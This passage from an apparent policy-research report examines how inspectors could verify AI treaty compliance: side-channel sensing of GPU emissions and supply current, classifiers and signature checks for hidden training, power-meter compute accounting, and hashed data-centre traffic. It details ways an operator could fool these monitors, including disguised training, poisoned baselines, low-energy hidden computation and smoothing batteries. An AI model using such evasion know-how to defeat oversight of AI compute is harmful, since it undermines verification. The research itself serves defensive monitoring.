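Other researchers have studied *edge GPUs*, small chips that could fit in a robot or a drone. *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, by Horváth, Chmielewski and colleagues (2024), is about extracting the layout of CNNs, a type of network widely used to recognise images. *BarraCUDA* (2023) concludes that edge GPUs leak weights as well. In *Kraken* (2026), Horváth, Shumailov and colleagues extend such attacks to the far field, the region where emissions spread out as ordinary radio waves. For a small source at 1 GHz, that region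 begins about 5 cm away, so a far-field attack does not necessarily work from across the street.

A model's architecture is far easier to steal than its weights. The architecture may consist of a few hundred numbers, while a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights contains a billion times as much data as a typical 128-bit encryption key. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that extracting weights by measuring a chip's power use is harder than people think. The operator of a large model therefore has more immediate reason to worry about theft of the architecture than theft of the weights.

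The layout alone can still be useful to an enemy. Maia and colleagues mention *transfer attacks*, in which an attacker builds a similar network, finds inputs that fool it and uses them against the original. If a drone uses the original network to recognise tanks, the enemy could look for a camouflage pattern that makes the network classify a tank as a lorry.

So a sensor can reveal part of a design even though nobody gives it any code. A more sensitive sensor might detect a change of weights, but its raw signal would also contain more information about the weights.

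### Who has to trust the sensor

The most obvious remedy is an information barrier like the one for warheads. The sensor would analyse the emissions internally, delete the recording and send only "match" or "no match" at fixed times. Both sides would have to trust the sensor, and choosing it at random from a batch would help here too.

The baseline dictionary also needs protection, because it records in detail how the secret software behaves. It could stay inside the sealed sensor while the inspector kept only its hash. Both sides would have to approve any new dictionary. Otherwise, an inspector could load the patterns of a well-known network and, if no alarm went off, learn that the operator was using the same design.

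The operator could cheat by running the forbidden function while engineers record the baseline. The function's patterns would then enter the dictionary and never set off an alarm. Khan and colleagues assume that the baseline is genuine. An inspector can't assume this, so they would need to check the software's hash before the recording and control which functions the operator runs.

An analogue filter that removes rapid variations would make the sensor coarser, so it would record less. The filter is simple enough for both sides to examine, and once it is sealed in place, no software update can recover what it removes. The operator would then not need to trust the rest of the sensor as much, though the inspector would still depend on the sensor's alarm.

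Coarser measurement makes small changes harder to detect. A monitor that preceded IDEA measured only the frequencies of loops, and outside loops it could detect only insertions of more than 500,000 instructions. That sensitivity might be enough to detect a hidden AI program, which may need billions of operations to recognise one image, but not a changed setting that lets a drone fire by itself. A filter may also fail to hide a network's layout. Each layer usually lasts much longer than a single instruction, so averaging the signal would blur the instructions long before the layers.

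Zajic and colleagues report testing their system from up to 600 feet (183 metres) away, which suggests that a spy might also be able to listen from outside a building. A metal enclosure around both the computer and the sensor would keep outsiders from receiving the emissions. It would not protect the operator from the sensor itself, which would still receive the full signal and need a cable to send out its alarm.

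An enclosure also makes it harder for the inspector to see which computer the sensor is picking up. An operator could put a second computer running the certified software next to the sensor and shield the real one. Khan and colleagues' system would be easy to fool this way, because it ignores signal strength so that moving the antenna doesn't cause false alarms. The inspector would have to examine the inside of the enclosure before sealing it, and would then rely on the seal as much as on the sensor.

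## A GPU watched through its supply current

Emission monitors like IDEA may not detect that an operator has retrained a model, because the new weights run through the same program as the old ones. The retraining itself is easier to detect, because it makes a GPU do work that it never does when it only runs a finished model, and this changes the current the GPU draws. An inspector with a probe on the power cable might therefore detect retraining as it happens. This would suit an agreement that lets a data centre run approved models but not train new ones.

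Here the inspector certifies what the GPU is used for. During the inspection, the operator shows which kinds of work it will do on the GPU, and afterwards the inspector checks whether the supply current still looks like the current drawn by that work. Tests so far have used a Rogowski coil as the probe, a loop around the cable that picks up the magnetic field of a changing current. The inspector can own the probe and doesn't have to rely on anything the server reports.

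### Recognising training or recognising permitted work

A probe can take millions of measurements a second, so software has to interpret them. One option is a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples to tell training from permitted work. The inspector produces many examples of both on their own GPUs, including some of disguised training, and then applies the classifier to measurements from the operator's GPUs. The classifier also has to work on chips and software that were not among the examples, and on disguises that the inspector did not think of.

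The other option is a *signature check*, which follows Scher and Thiergart's idea of recording a baseline of permitted work while the inspector briefly has access to the code. The inspector later investigates anything that does not resemble the baseline. This requires no examples of forbidden work, and it makes cheating harder because hidden training has to look like one of the few things the operator has declared, not just unlike training. But the operator must declare everything it does on the GPU and let the inspector back in whenever its work changes significantly.

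### What a training step looks like

A language model learns in steps, which typically have three phases:

1. In the *forward pass*, the model processes some text and predicts each next word.
2. In the *backward pass*, the GPU works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error in those predictions. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass.
3. In the *optimiser update*, the GPU changes the weights slightly to reduce the error.

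Inference runs only the forward pass, while training also runs a backward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, conclude that training on a text takes about three times as much energy as reading it, and that no disguise can change this. However, an operator can train on a third as much text and use about the same energy as inference on the full amount. Energy consumption alone is therefore not a reliable sign of training, so the inspector also has to look at how the current varies over time.

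The optimiser update stands out most. The GPU has to read billions of weights from memory and write them back, but it does little arithmetic on each one. Its arithmetic units are idle for much of this time, so the current dips briefly before the next forward pass.

### Classifiers taught to recognise training

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, put a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200, a GPU for data centres, and measured the current about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 openly available language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 other workloads, such as sorting numbers. When tested on models that were not among its examples, their classifier correctly labelled 97% of the recordings as training, inference or non-AI work, compared with the 55% it would have scored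 by labelling everything as training.

Gargiulo and Kulp next acted as a dishonest operator and made 680 recordings of training under four disguises. They trained the classifier on three disguises at a time and tested it on the one left out. It recognised at least 99% of the training in three of these tests. In the hardest test, the disguise hid small, infrequent updates in long stretches of ordinary inference, and the classifier recognised only 48% to 88% of the training. An update took up about 1% of each recording, or 50 milliseconds, so it hardly affected the averages the classifier relied on.

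They raised detection in this case to at least 98% by adding a rule that flags a single short, deep dip in the current. This figure is less reassuring than it looks, because they already knew how the disguise affected the current when they designed the rule. An inspector would not know this about a new disguise. They set the rule's sensitivity so that it added no false alarms on the recordings they used for tuning, but it added some on recordings they had held back.

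The disguises cut training speed by between 28% and 69%, so a 100-day run would take between 139 and 326 days. The delay gives the inspector more time to notice something, though a state might accept it if the model mattered enough.

Rahman and Tajdari used no probe. They relied on *telemetry*, a GPU's own readings of its power, temperature, memory use and so on, sampled once a second. Their classifier was about 98% accurate across nine types of Nvidia GPU, and it mistook about 3% of other work for training. When they left one type of GPU out of the examples it learned from, it was still more than 99% accurate on that type. This suggests that an inspector could train a classifier on their own chips and use it on an operator's.

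They also ran a five-round contest between the classifier and disguised training. The classifier always recognised disguises it had seen before. Its worst result against unfamiliar ones was 43%, when the training again consisted of small updates diluted with inference and the operator also knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. Some tactics in that round escaped the earlier version up to 94% of the time. The contest favours the inspector only if the inspector learns of new disguises, and a real operator could develop one in private, test it on its own copy of the classifier and never reveal it.

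Training spread over several GPUs was much harder to hide. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it under every disguise, partly because the GPUs have to exchange data in a recognisable pattern. Large models need thousands of GPUs, so this result may matter more than the 43%. However, Rahman and Tajdari never used more than eight GPUs at once.

Telemetry's weakness is that software under the operator's control reads it. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this software could invent readings or replay old ones. Rahman and Tajdari accept that their results hold only if the hardware protects the readings, which brings back the problem of whose chip both sides would trust. An external meter can also pick up things that the GPU's telemetry misses. When Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a power meter, some disguises made the computer's main processor work much harder, and the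 meter registered extra power that did not appear in the GPU's own readings.

### A signature check on one GPU

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a signature check on a single H200, recording 23.4 hours of supply current while the GPU ran a small language model with 168 million weights. Kimpson knew of no earlier test that used signals from outside the chip. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* describes a related method that also learns from one class of examples, but uses the GPU's telemetry.

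The declared work was *prefill* (the model reads a prompt), *decode* (it generates the answer piece by piece) and idling. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, while during decode they mostly wait for data from memory, so the two look different in the current. Kimpson also recorded undisguised training, training disguised in five ways, and work unrelated to AI.

The check works as follows:

1. A program cuts the recording into windows of five seconds. For each window it calculates 25 numbers that describe how quickly and how regularly the current varies, regardless of how large it is.
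2. An *isolation forest* learns from windows of declared work. It repeatedly divides them at random, for instance into those with a faster and a slower rhythm. A typical window has many similar neighbours and takes many divisions to separate from them, while an odd one is soon alone. The sooner a window is alone, the higher its score.
3. Separate recordings of declared work, made on another day, set the threshold. Kimpson put it at the score that 5% of these windows exceed.
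4. Afterwards, the monitor scores the latest five seconds once every second. It raises an alarm when three out of five successive windows exceed the threshold, and stops after five in a row that don't.

The baseline therefore consists of a *learning set*, from which the program learns what declared work looks like, and a *threshold set*, which is used to decide how much deviation to tolerate.

Kimpson hid periods of training, each lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in a day of declared inference. The monitor detected all 188 that the recording captured in full, with a median delay of 3 seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. Even weekly surprise visits would almost certainly miss a few minutes of training.

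During 8.8 hours of declared work on the same day, the monitor raised one false alarm, which came while the GPU was idle. The GPU ran decode for only 29 minutes and was idle the rest of the time. That is too little decode to show that false alarms are rare when the GPU is busy. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during decode could be as high as six an hour. The day included no prefill.

In separate recordings where training and inference ran side by side on the GPU, the check flagged every window. It flagged at least 99.9% of windows under each of the other disguises. These recordings date from when Kimpson was still developing the method, so they are weaker evidence than the test-day results.

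The margin was also thin, with a lowest score of 0.658 in the best-disguised run against a threshold of 0.629. An operator who could adjust the disguise to lower its score by another 0.03 would escape detection, and Kimpson did not test such an operator. The operator might not need to see the inspector's program, since it could record its own declared work and build a similar one. Rahman and Tajdari's last round suggests that adapting to a detector can be very effective.

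### What the alarm means

Kimpson also trained a classifier on the same GPU, using examples of declared work, training and disguises. It detected the hidden periods of training as well as the signature check did, but raised three false alarms during the 29 minutes of decode. The main advantage of the signature check was that it did almost as well or better without any examples of training.

Classifiers trained on other recordings did much worse. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published data. The one trained on examples of disguised training wrongly flagged all of the declared prefill. The one trained without those examples flagged only about 2% of the prefill but completely missed one of the three side-by-side runs. An inspector could not have known in advance which mistake to expect. The comparison is not quite fair to Gargiulo and Kulp, because Kimpson's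 versions were only 91% accurate on their recordings, compared with the 97% they had reported.

An alarm from a signature check also means less than one from a classifier, because it shows only that the GPU did something undeclared, which may have nothing to do with training. Kimpson's monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the GPU did ordinary non-AI work. It also flagged every window of a training run that discarded its updates and so never changed the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an "anomaly" in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions but is not yet an accusation.

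The treaty therefore has to require the operator to declare all work. Otherwise, the operator could answer every alarm by claiming that the GPU was doing some other work that was permitted. Declaring everything is a heavy burden for a company that changes its software every week.

Some violations would probably not cause an alarm. If the operator trained the model on GPUs that the inspector didn't know about and copied the new weights to the monitored GPU, the current during decode would look much the same as before. The inspector could also learn little from the current about what the model is for, because a model that summarises medical records and one that selects targets could produce very similar readings.

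### Loud and silent failure

Kimpson's most useful experiments show what happens when the baseline is wrong. A *loud failure* causes alarms during declared work, so the inspector can tell that something is wrong. In a *silent failure*, the monitor misses hidden training but raises no alarms during declared work, so the inspector can't tell it from a working monitor.

The operator had declared decode, prefill and idling. Kimpson left some of these out of the baseline, as a careless inspector might, and ran the monitor on the same test day:

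| Learning set | Threshold set | Hidden training | During declared idling | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idling | Decode, idling | All 188 periods detected | One alarm | None |
| Decode | Decode | Alarm already on at the start of 164 of 188 periods | In alarm 99.97% of the time | Loud |
| Decode | Decode, idling | All 188 periods missed | No alarms | Silent |

Both sets contained only decode, with no examples of an idle GPU, so the program flagged idling as suspicious. This makes the monitor useless, but the inspector would soon notice.

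In the silent case, the program still had not learned what idling looks like, so it gave idle windows high scores. These windows were now also in the threshold set, and the rule allows only 5% of that set to exceed the threshold. The threshold therefore rose from 0.569 to 0.786 so that most idle windows would pass, which also put it above the scores of hidden training.

This can happen without anyone cheating. An inspector tired of alarms during idling might record some idle time and raise the threshold until the alarms stopped. The program would then fail silently instead of raising false alarms. The safe remedy is to add the idle recordings to the learning set too, so that the program no longer flags them as unusual.

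### Witnessing the baseline

An operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by training while the inspector records the baseline. Kimpson's threshold set contained 340 windows, or about 28 minutes of declared work. Adding only 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, reduced detection of the best-disguised run from 100% to zero.

There are now 358 windows, and the rule allows 5% of them, or about 18, to exceed the threshold. The 18 training windows score higher than almost all the declared work, so they use up nearly all of this allowance. The threshold therefore rises to the level of the training scores, and anything that scores slightly lower passes as normal.

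If the learning set includes training, the program learns it as part of the declared work. Kimpson added about 4 minutes of training to 57 minutes of declared work. The monitor then missed all of a later run that adjusted every weight in the model, though it still caught one that adjusted only a small set of additional weights. Completely hiding the best-disguised run required a learning set that was 60% training.

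An inspector therefore has to be sure that the operator cannot train during the recording. This is the golden-warhead problem again, and here a minute and a half of the wrong activity can spoil the reference. Scher and Thiergart admit that inspectors could have difficulty knowing whether the code they see is the code that is running. Attestation could help, but the check would then depend on trusting the chip, which the probe was supposed to make unnecessary.

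One recording session is not enough either. Baselines that Kimpson built from about four minutes of decode on a single day flagged 29% of decode from other days, compared with 11% of the rest of the same run. Idling also varied, and the full check flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day but 9% on the following day. Recording over several days lets the program learn this variation, so that it does not flag it as a violation. But each session also gives the operator another chance to slip in some training.

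An inspector can find a silent failure by running known training on the GPU and checking that the monitor raises an alarm. Kimpson's check flagged all of the undisguised training with a good baseline, but only 0.17% with the baseline that had gone wrong because of idling, so a single test run would have exposed the problem.

The same test would not have exposed the minute and a half of training in the threshold set. With that baseline, the check missed all of the best-disguised run but still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, which scores high enough to exceed even a raised threshold. Kimpson concludes that test runs must resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would. But to prepare such runs, the inspector has to guess how the operator might disguise its training. The signature check was supposed to avoid this guesswork, but the inspector still needs examples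 of disguises to test the monitor, even though the monitor itself needs none.

### What the current reveals about the model

The probe gives the inspector no code or weights, but the raw current may reveal a good deal. Maia and colleagues also put their magnetic sensor on a GPU's power cable, and its readings revealed a network's layout. Gargiulo and Kulp add that, for one type of model, other researchers have used physical signals to reconstruct the text users had typed.

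An inspector could measure less often, which might protect the operator's design secrets, and still recognise training. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, from 9.8 million to 38,000 measurements a second, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.6% to 94.6%. Most of the useful signal is in fairly slow variations, below about 20,000 cycles a second, so a much cruder probe could be enough.

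Nobody has shown how much design information such a cut removes. As with the filter on an emission sensor, a network's layers might still be visible. If a layer took one millisecond, even the slowest setting would sample it 38 times. Repeating Maia and colleagues' attack at the lower rate would show whether it still works. Until then, the result shows only that the inspector doesn't need the full rate, not that the reduced rate protects the operator's design secrets.

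Rahman and Tajdari describe their telemetry as privacy-preserving because it does not access the weights, the training data or the settings. One reading a second is too slow to follow a model's individual layers, but the readings include the amount of memory in use, from which an inspector could estimate the model's size. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, for instance, needs about 140 gigabytes for the weights alone.

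The signature check weakens secrecy in two more ways. An inspector needs access to the code whenever the operator records a baseline, and can tell from a request for a new baseline that the operator is about to change something important. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a neutral party, or inspectors who live at the data centre and have little contact with their own government. An information barrier would also keep the raw signal from the inspector.

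### From one GPU to ten thousand

Kimpson tested one GPU with one small model, but an AI data centre may have tens of thousands of GPUs and run many models for users whose requests vary all day. The baseline would have to include every kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how much recording that would take. It is also not known whether one probe could monitor several GPUs at once.

False alarms are the most obvious difficulty. If 10,000 GPUs each raised one every 8.8 hours, there would be about 27,000 a day. If each took ten minutes to investigate, the work would occupy nearly 570 people on eight-hour shifts. These figures are only illustrative, because most of the 8.8 hours were idle time and the rate in a busy data centre could be much higher or lower. Kimpson's 29 minutes of decode were too short to rule out a rate as high as six an hour per GPU, which would mean more than 1.4 million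 false alarms a day.

Looking at all the GPUs together might help, because large training runs use many at once. Suppose each false alarm lasts ten seconds and the GPUs raise them independently. At one false alarm per GPU every 8.8 hours, about three of the 10,000 GPUs would be in alarm at any moment, while a training run on 1,000 GPUs would set off about 1,000 alarms. An inspector could ignore anything below 30 simultaneous alarms and hardly ever have a false alarm. But a software update on every server could set them all off together, and an operator could train a smaller model on 20 GPUs without reaching that threshold. Nobody has yet tested a signature check on such a group.

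An inspector could also put a single meter on the whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the rhythm of training in a data centre's total power consumption. When many GPUs train one model together, they all calculate and then all pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power rises and falls. This rhythm drifts as chips heat up or slow down, so the method has to track it. In simulations using five-minute observations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training and raised false alarms in 1% of observations without training, which would be about three false alarms a day for the entire building.

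The most effective disguise tested, which made the rhythm very irregular, hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small experiments, the operator also needed roughly two to four times as much computing to get an equally good model when using the disguise.

These results come from a mathematical model of a data centre's power, because Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real one. Their method is meant to detect training that many GPUs carry out in step, but it detects only a regular cycle, so other machinery with a similar rhythm would also trigger it.

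## How much hidden computation a power meter can exclude

An inspector who recognises training from a GPU's current still does not know how much computation the training used, and some rules depend on that amount. For example, a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single additions or multiplications).

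An inspector could check such a limit by *compute accounting*. The operator declares the work its GPUs have done, and the inspector compares this with an estimate of their total work. If the declared work accounts for nearly all of the total, the GPUs could not also have done a large hidden training run. The two figures may differ even if the operator is honest. Scher and Thiergart point out that GPUs often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

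*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared work an operator could hide from a power meter, and finds that power alone excludes very little. A meter is still appealing as a way to estimate total computation, because every operation uses energy, the inspector can own the meter, and a reading of total energy use reveals far less about the design than a detailed recording of the current.

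### Why different work can use the same energy

A GPU's power consumption is roughly *P* = *r* × *F* + *P*₀, where *F* is the number of operations per second, *r* is the energy per operation, and *P*₀ is the overhead power the GPU draws even when it calculates nothing.

The meter measures only *P*. If it reads 300 watts and the overhead is 60, the other 240 watts could come from 120 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) each, or from 240 trillion at 1 picojoule each.

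The operator controls most of what determines *r*. A GPU can calculate with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 binary digits, and shorter numbers take less energy. Multiplying zeros also takes less energy than multiplying random numbers, because transistors use energy when they switch and zeros make fewer of them switch. Fetching data from distant memory takes more energy than fetching it from nearby memory. The energy per operation also rises with the square of the voltage, which usually goes up with the GPU's clock speed.

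### The energy limit and the capacity limit

Since the inspector doesn't know how much energy each declared operation took, they can raise an alarm only if the total exceeds the most energy the declared work could plausibly have used plus the highest plausible overhead. A cheating operator does the declared work with as little energy as possible, keeps the overhead low and uses the remaining energy below that threshold for hidden work.

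Kimpson and colleagues express the hidden work as a share of the GPU's *capacity*, the number of operations it could do in the period at full speed in the declared number format. The energy available then limits the hidden work to:

*h* × (*r*hi − *r*lo) / *r*cov + *b*

- *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work takes up.
- *r*hi and *r*lo are the highest and lowest energy that a declared operation might take.
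- *r*cov is the lowest energy that a hidden ("covert") operation might take.
- *b* is the overhead slack: the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy, divided by the energy it would take to fill the GPU's whole capacity with hidden operations.

Hidden work also needs time on the GPU. The declared work takes up at least a share *h* of the period, so the capacity limit is:

*g* × (1 − *h*)

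Here *g* is how many times faster the GPU calculates in the hidden work's number format than in the declared format. The hidden work has to stay within both limits, so the smaller limit applies.

For example, let declared operations cost between 1.0 and 1.4 picojoules and hidden ones 0.8, with an overhead slack of 0.1 and *g* = 2. If the declared work takes up half the capacity, the energy limit is 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.35, and the capacity limit is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. The inspector therefore cannot exclude hidden work equal to 0.35 of capacity. Other values of *h* give:

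| Declared work (*h*) | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work the inspector cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1.00 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |

More declared work gives hidden work more cover but leaves less time for it. Because the operator chooses *h*, the inspector must assume the worst value, which is 0.48 here. Over 30 days, that is as much as the GPU could do in two weeks at full speed.

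### What an A100 could hide

Kimpson and colleagues measured these quantities on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU. They multiplied large tables of numbers in 60 combinations of number format, memory arrangement and type of data. Each operation used between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules. The energy varied 13.5-fold with the format alone, nearly twofold with the values in the tables, and only 4% with the memory arrangement. For 16-bit numbers, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

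The idle GPU drew 63 watts when cold and up to 96 watts just after heavy work. Increasing amounts of hidden work were added to a fixed amount of declared work, and the extra energy was measured. The hidden operations that used the least energy, 8-bit multiplications of zeros, took about 0.51 picojoules each. The A100's top speed for 8-bit numbers is twice that for 16-bit numbers, so *g* is 2.

With 16-bit declared work, the energy limit is about 2.14*h* + 0.26. The energy and capacity limits are equal, at 1.16, when *h* is 0.42. In this worst case, the inspector cannot exclude hidden work equal to 116% of the GPU's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is measured in 16-bit operations and the hidden operations are faster.

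Operators may be unable to reach 1.16, because the calculation assumes that declared and hidden work both use as little energy as possible while overhead is at its lowest. Kimpson and colleagues therefore tried to cheat a meter. In a ten-second window, an "honest" run did declared work on values that took a lot of energy to process, then idled. A cheating run did the same number of declared operations on values that took little energy, and added hidden 8-bit work until it used about as much energy as the honest run. It hid 0.41 of capacity without triggering the alarm. Given the bands they measured, the true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

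Much of this hidden work might be useless to a real cheater. The hidden operations in the test used 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of a real language model on real text, each operation used at least 2.5 picojoules. At 2.5 picojoules per operation, the energy that powered 0.41 of capacity in the test would power only about 0.09.

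On the other hand, they could not vary the GPU's clock speed, and therefore its voltage, but an operator could. They estimate that doing so would change the energy per operation by a factor of about 1.5, which would let a cheater hide more computation.

### What the inspector can add

The figure of 1.16 already assumes that the inspector has checked the number format of the declared work. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much further checks and assumptions would lower it, each added to the ones before:

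| What the inspector adds | What the operator gives up | Hidden work the inspector cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|
| A check of the declared number format | Secrecy about the format | 1.16 |
| Observation of the clock speed and of where the data are stored | Control of the clock, or secrecy about it | Not calculated |
| Re-running the declared work | Exclusive control of its code, weights and data | 0.34 |
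| An assumption that hidden work costs as much as the measured language-model work | Nothing | 0.071 |
| An assumption that the GPU is never cold | Nothing | 0.059 |

Checking the number format removes the largest uncertainty and reveals only a small part of the design, though a developer who had learned to train models with numbers of unusually few bits might want to keep that secret.

The inspector can measure how much energy the declared work takes by re-running it on their own hardware. The operator can then no longer pass off work that uses little energy as work that uses a lot. Kimpson and colleagues assume that a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation remains, because the inspector's GPUs differ slightly from the operator's. Results from other A100s were within 2–3% of those from the first, which supports this assumption for GPUs of the same model. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which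 they suggest for GPUs from different manufacturers, the result would be about 0.54 instead of 0.34.

The operator would have to load its secrets onto machines that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest a *trusted cluster*, in which the inspector supplies and secures the computers while the operator supervises their use and controls what information leaves the building.

Re-running the work helps only if the inspector knows the clock speed at which the operator's GPU ran. Otherwise, the operator could have used a different voltage, and the inspector's measurement would not show how much energy the work used in the data centre. The result would then stay at about 1, hardly better than with the format check alone. The chip could report its clock speed, the data centre could lock it, or an antenna beside the rack might detect it. Relying on the chip's report would mean trusting the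 chip again, and locking the clock would stop the operator from adjusting its GPUs to save power. Kimpson and colleagues write that none of these methods is ready for use, so the inspector cannot yet achieve 0.34.

The last two steps rely on assumptions rather than new information for the inspector. The first of these assumes that each of the cheater's operations uses at least 2.53 picojoules, based on measurements of two arrangements of one language model's layer. That is plausible for a cheater who runs a similar model, but another kind of useful work might use less energy per operation. The second assumes that a GPU busy throughout the period cannot have the low overhead of a cold one. About 70% of the remaining 0.059 comes from uncertainty about the overhead, so a trusted reading of the overhead would lower the result to 0.030.

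An inspector could instead assume that a cheater needs 16-bit numbers to train a powerful model. That assumption alone would lower the figure from 1.16 to 0.66, because the hidden work would use more energy and run more slowly.

In 100 days, 100,000 A100s could do about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations. If the single-GPU results applied to all of them, the figure of 1.16 would allow a hidden run about three times the old American reporting threshold, and the figure of 0.059 would allow one about a sixth of that threshold. Kimpson and colleagues have no formula for a group of GPUs, because the operator also chooses how to divide the declared work among the GPUs.

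### Counting hours as well as energy

Baker and colleagues describe another method, counting how long the GPUs were busy. If 1,000 GPUs are busy for 30 days, they use 720,000 GPU-hours. If efficient software could have done the declared work in 600,000, the operator has to explain the other 120,000. This prevents an operator from passing off hidden work as slow declared work, but an honest operator with inefficient software would fail the check too. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such an operator speed up its software, and also checking whether each hour's power pattern fits the declared work, which Kimpson tested on one GPU.

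Checking time and energy together is a stricter test than checking either alone. In the cheating experiment, the hidden work no longer fitted into the ten seconds once the declared work exceeded about 24% of capacity.

### Trusting the meter and the declaration

All these figures assume the meter is accurate and measures all the power. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden cables and unmetered generators, which inspectors would have to look for. Inspectors could also compare the readings with the building's cooling and heat output. To reassure the operator, they could read the meters only on site and under supervision, and let the operator examine a random sample of the devices.

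A few ordinary electricity meters could measure a whole building, but their readings would include cooling and other equipment, which adds to the uncertainty about overhead. Measuring each AI chip separately would be more precise but might require thousands of devices and changes to the servers. Kimpson and colleagues used the GPU's own energy counter in their experiments, so they did not test the external meter an inspector would use.

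The figures also assume that the declared work ran, which a power meter cannot show. In the example with invented values, suppose the operator declared work equal to half its capacity but did none of it. The energy allowed for that work could then be used for hidden work, and the energy limit would rise from 0.35 to 0.975. The inspector therefore has to recompute at least some of the declared work, even if they rely on a power meter for everything else.

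### Power traces from a whole building

The size of a building's power supply does not show that it contains AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), 10,000 chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 draw about 10 megawatts, and perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than that. A thousand of these chips draw about 1 megawatt, roughly as much as a large hospital.

At a known data centre, changes in power over time reveal more than the total. To find the rhythm of training in their simulations, Kimpson and colleagues adapted a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research:

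1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly each rhythm between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second stands out.
3. Find the path through the pieces that follows the strongest rhythms, with a penalty for every jump from one rhythm to another.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's average score exceeds a threshold.

If training gradually slows, the path can follow the change with only small penalties. A simpler test that looked for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of steady training but only 23% of training whose rhythm drifted substantially.

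The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An ordinary billing meter, which records a total every 15 or 30 minutes, would be useless for this.

The most effective disguise made the rhythm irregular by varying how much text the GPUs processed between updates of the weights. The GPUs stayed fully busy, but the model learned less from the same amount of text, which is why the disguise required extra computing. Nearly all the disguised runs that escaped detection for a day would have stayed undetected however long the inspector watched, because their rhythm hardly stood out from that of permitted work.

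Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate a large battery between the meter and the GPUs, which may be a better disguise. The battery would charge during each pause in the training and discharge during each burst of calculation, so the meter would show a steady load. A data centre might install one anyway to protect the electricity grid. The inspector could place a meter between the battery and the GPUs, or on the battery itself, which would charge and discharge in time with the training. A battery would not hide the total energy used, since it only changes when the building draws power from the grid.

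The GPUs themselves could cause false alarms. The A100's power management causes fluctuations at 0.31 to 0.45 cycles a second, partly within the range the method searches. The inspector could keep a list of such rhythms and ignore them, but an operator who knew the list could adjust its training to match a rhythm on it. The simulated false-alarm rate is also uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the part of their model that represents inference.

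If the agreement allows small training runs, the inspector must find out how large a run is as well as detect its rhythm. Working out the size again requires the total energy, with all its uncertainty.

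## A data centre whose incoming and outgoing traffic is hashed

A power meter cannot show whether the GPUs did the work the operator declared. The data entering and leaving the building can show more, because most computations are useless until somebody outside receives the result. Inspectors at the Votkinsk missile factory watched its gate for a similar reason. A data centre's equivalent of that gate is a bundle of optical fibres, but an inspector can't just read the traffic, because it contains customers' questions, the model's answers and sometimes the model itself.

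*Commit-and-challenge* is a way to check the traffic without reading it:

1. A device on the fibres hashes every message as it crosses the boundary and sends the inspector only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the messages themselves for an agreed period, such as a year.
3. The inspector later picks some of the hashes at random and challenges the operator to produce the messages behind them.
4. The operator loads these messages into a closed checking facility, together with the model and anything else needed to explain them.
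5. Computers in the facility hash the messages again to confirm that they are the ones that crossed the boundary. They then repeat the computation to see whether the declared model gives the recorded answer, and test whether the work was permitted.
6. Only the verdict leaves the facility.

The hash commits the operator to what it sent, because the operator cannot feasibly find an innocent message with the same hash as a forbidden one. Since the inspector chooses afterwards which messages to check, the operator has to be able to explain every message.

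The one-off inspection in this scheme covers the building's wiring, not its software. So the operator can update its models every day without setting off an alarm, as long as it keeps the old versions to explain old traffic.

### One packet's route through the gateway

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a device of this kind, the Secure Gateway Device. Suppose a customer sends a question to a chatbot. The question travels over the internet in packets, each with a *payload* (part of the question) and *headers* (addresses, sequence numbers and other delivery information). A computer at the edge of the data centre decrypts the packets, which then pass through the gateway to the AI servers. The answer takes the same route back. If the operator also encrypts traffic inside the building, the gateway hashes the encrypted version and the operator keeps the keys for later challenges.

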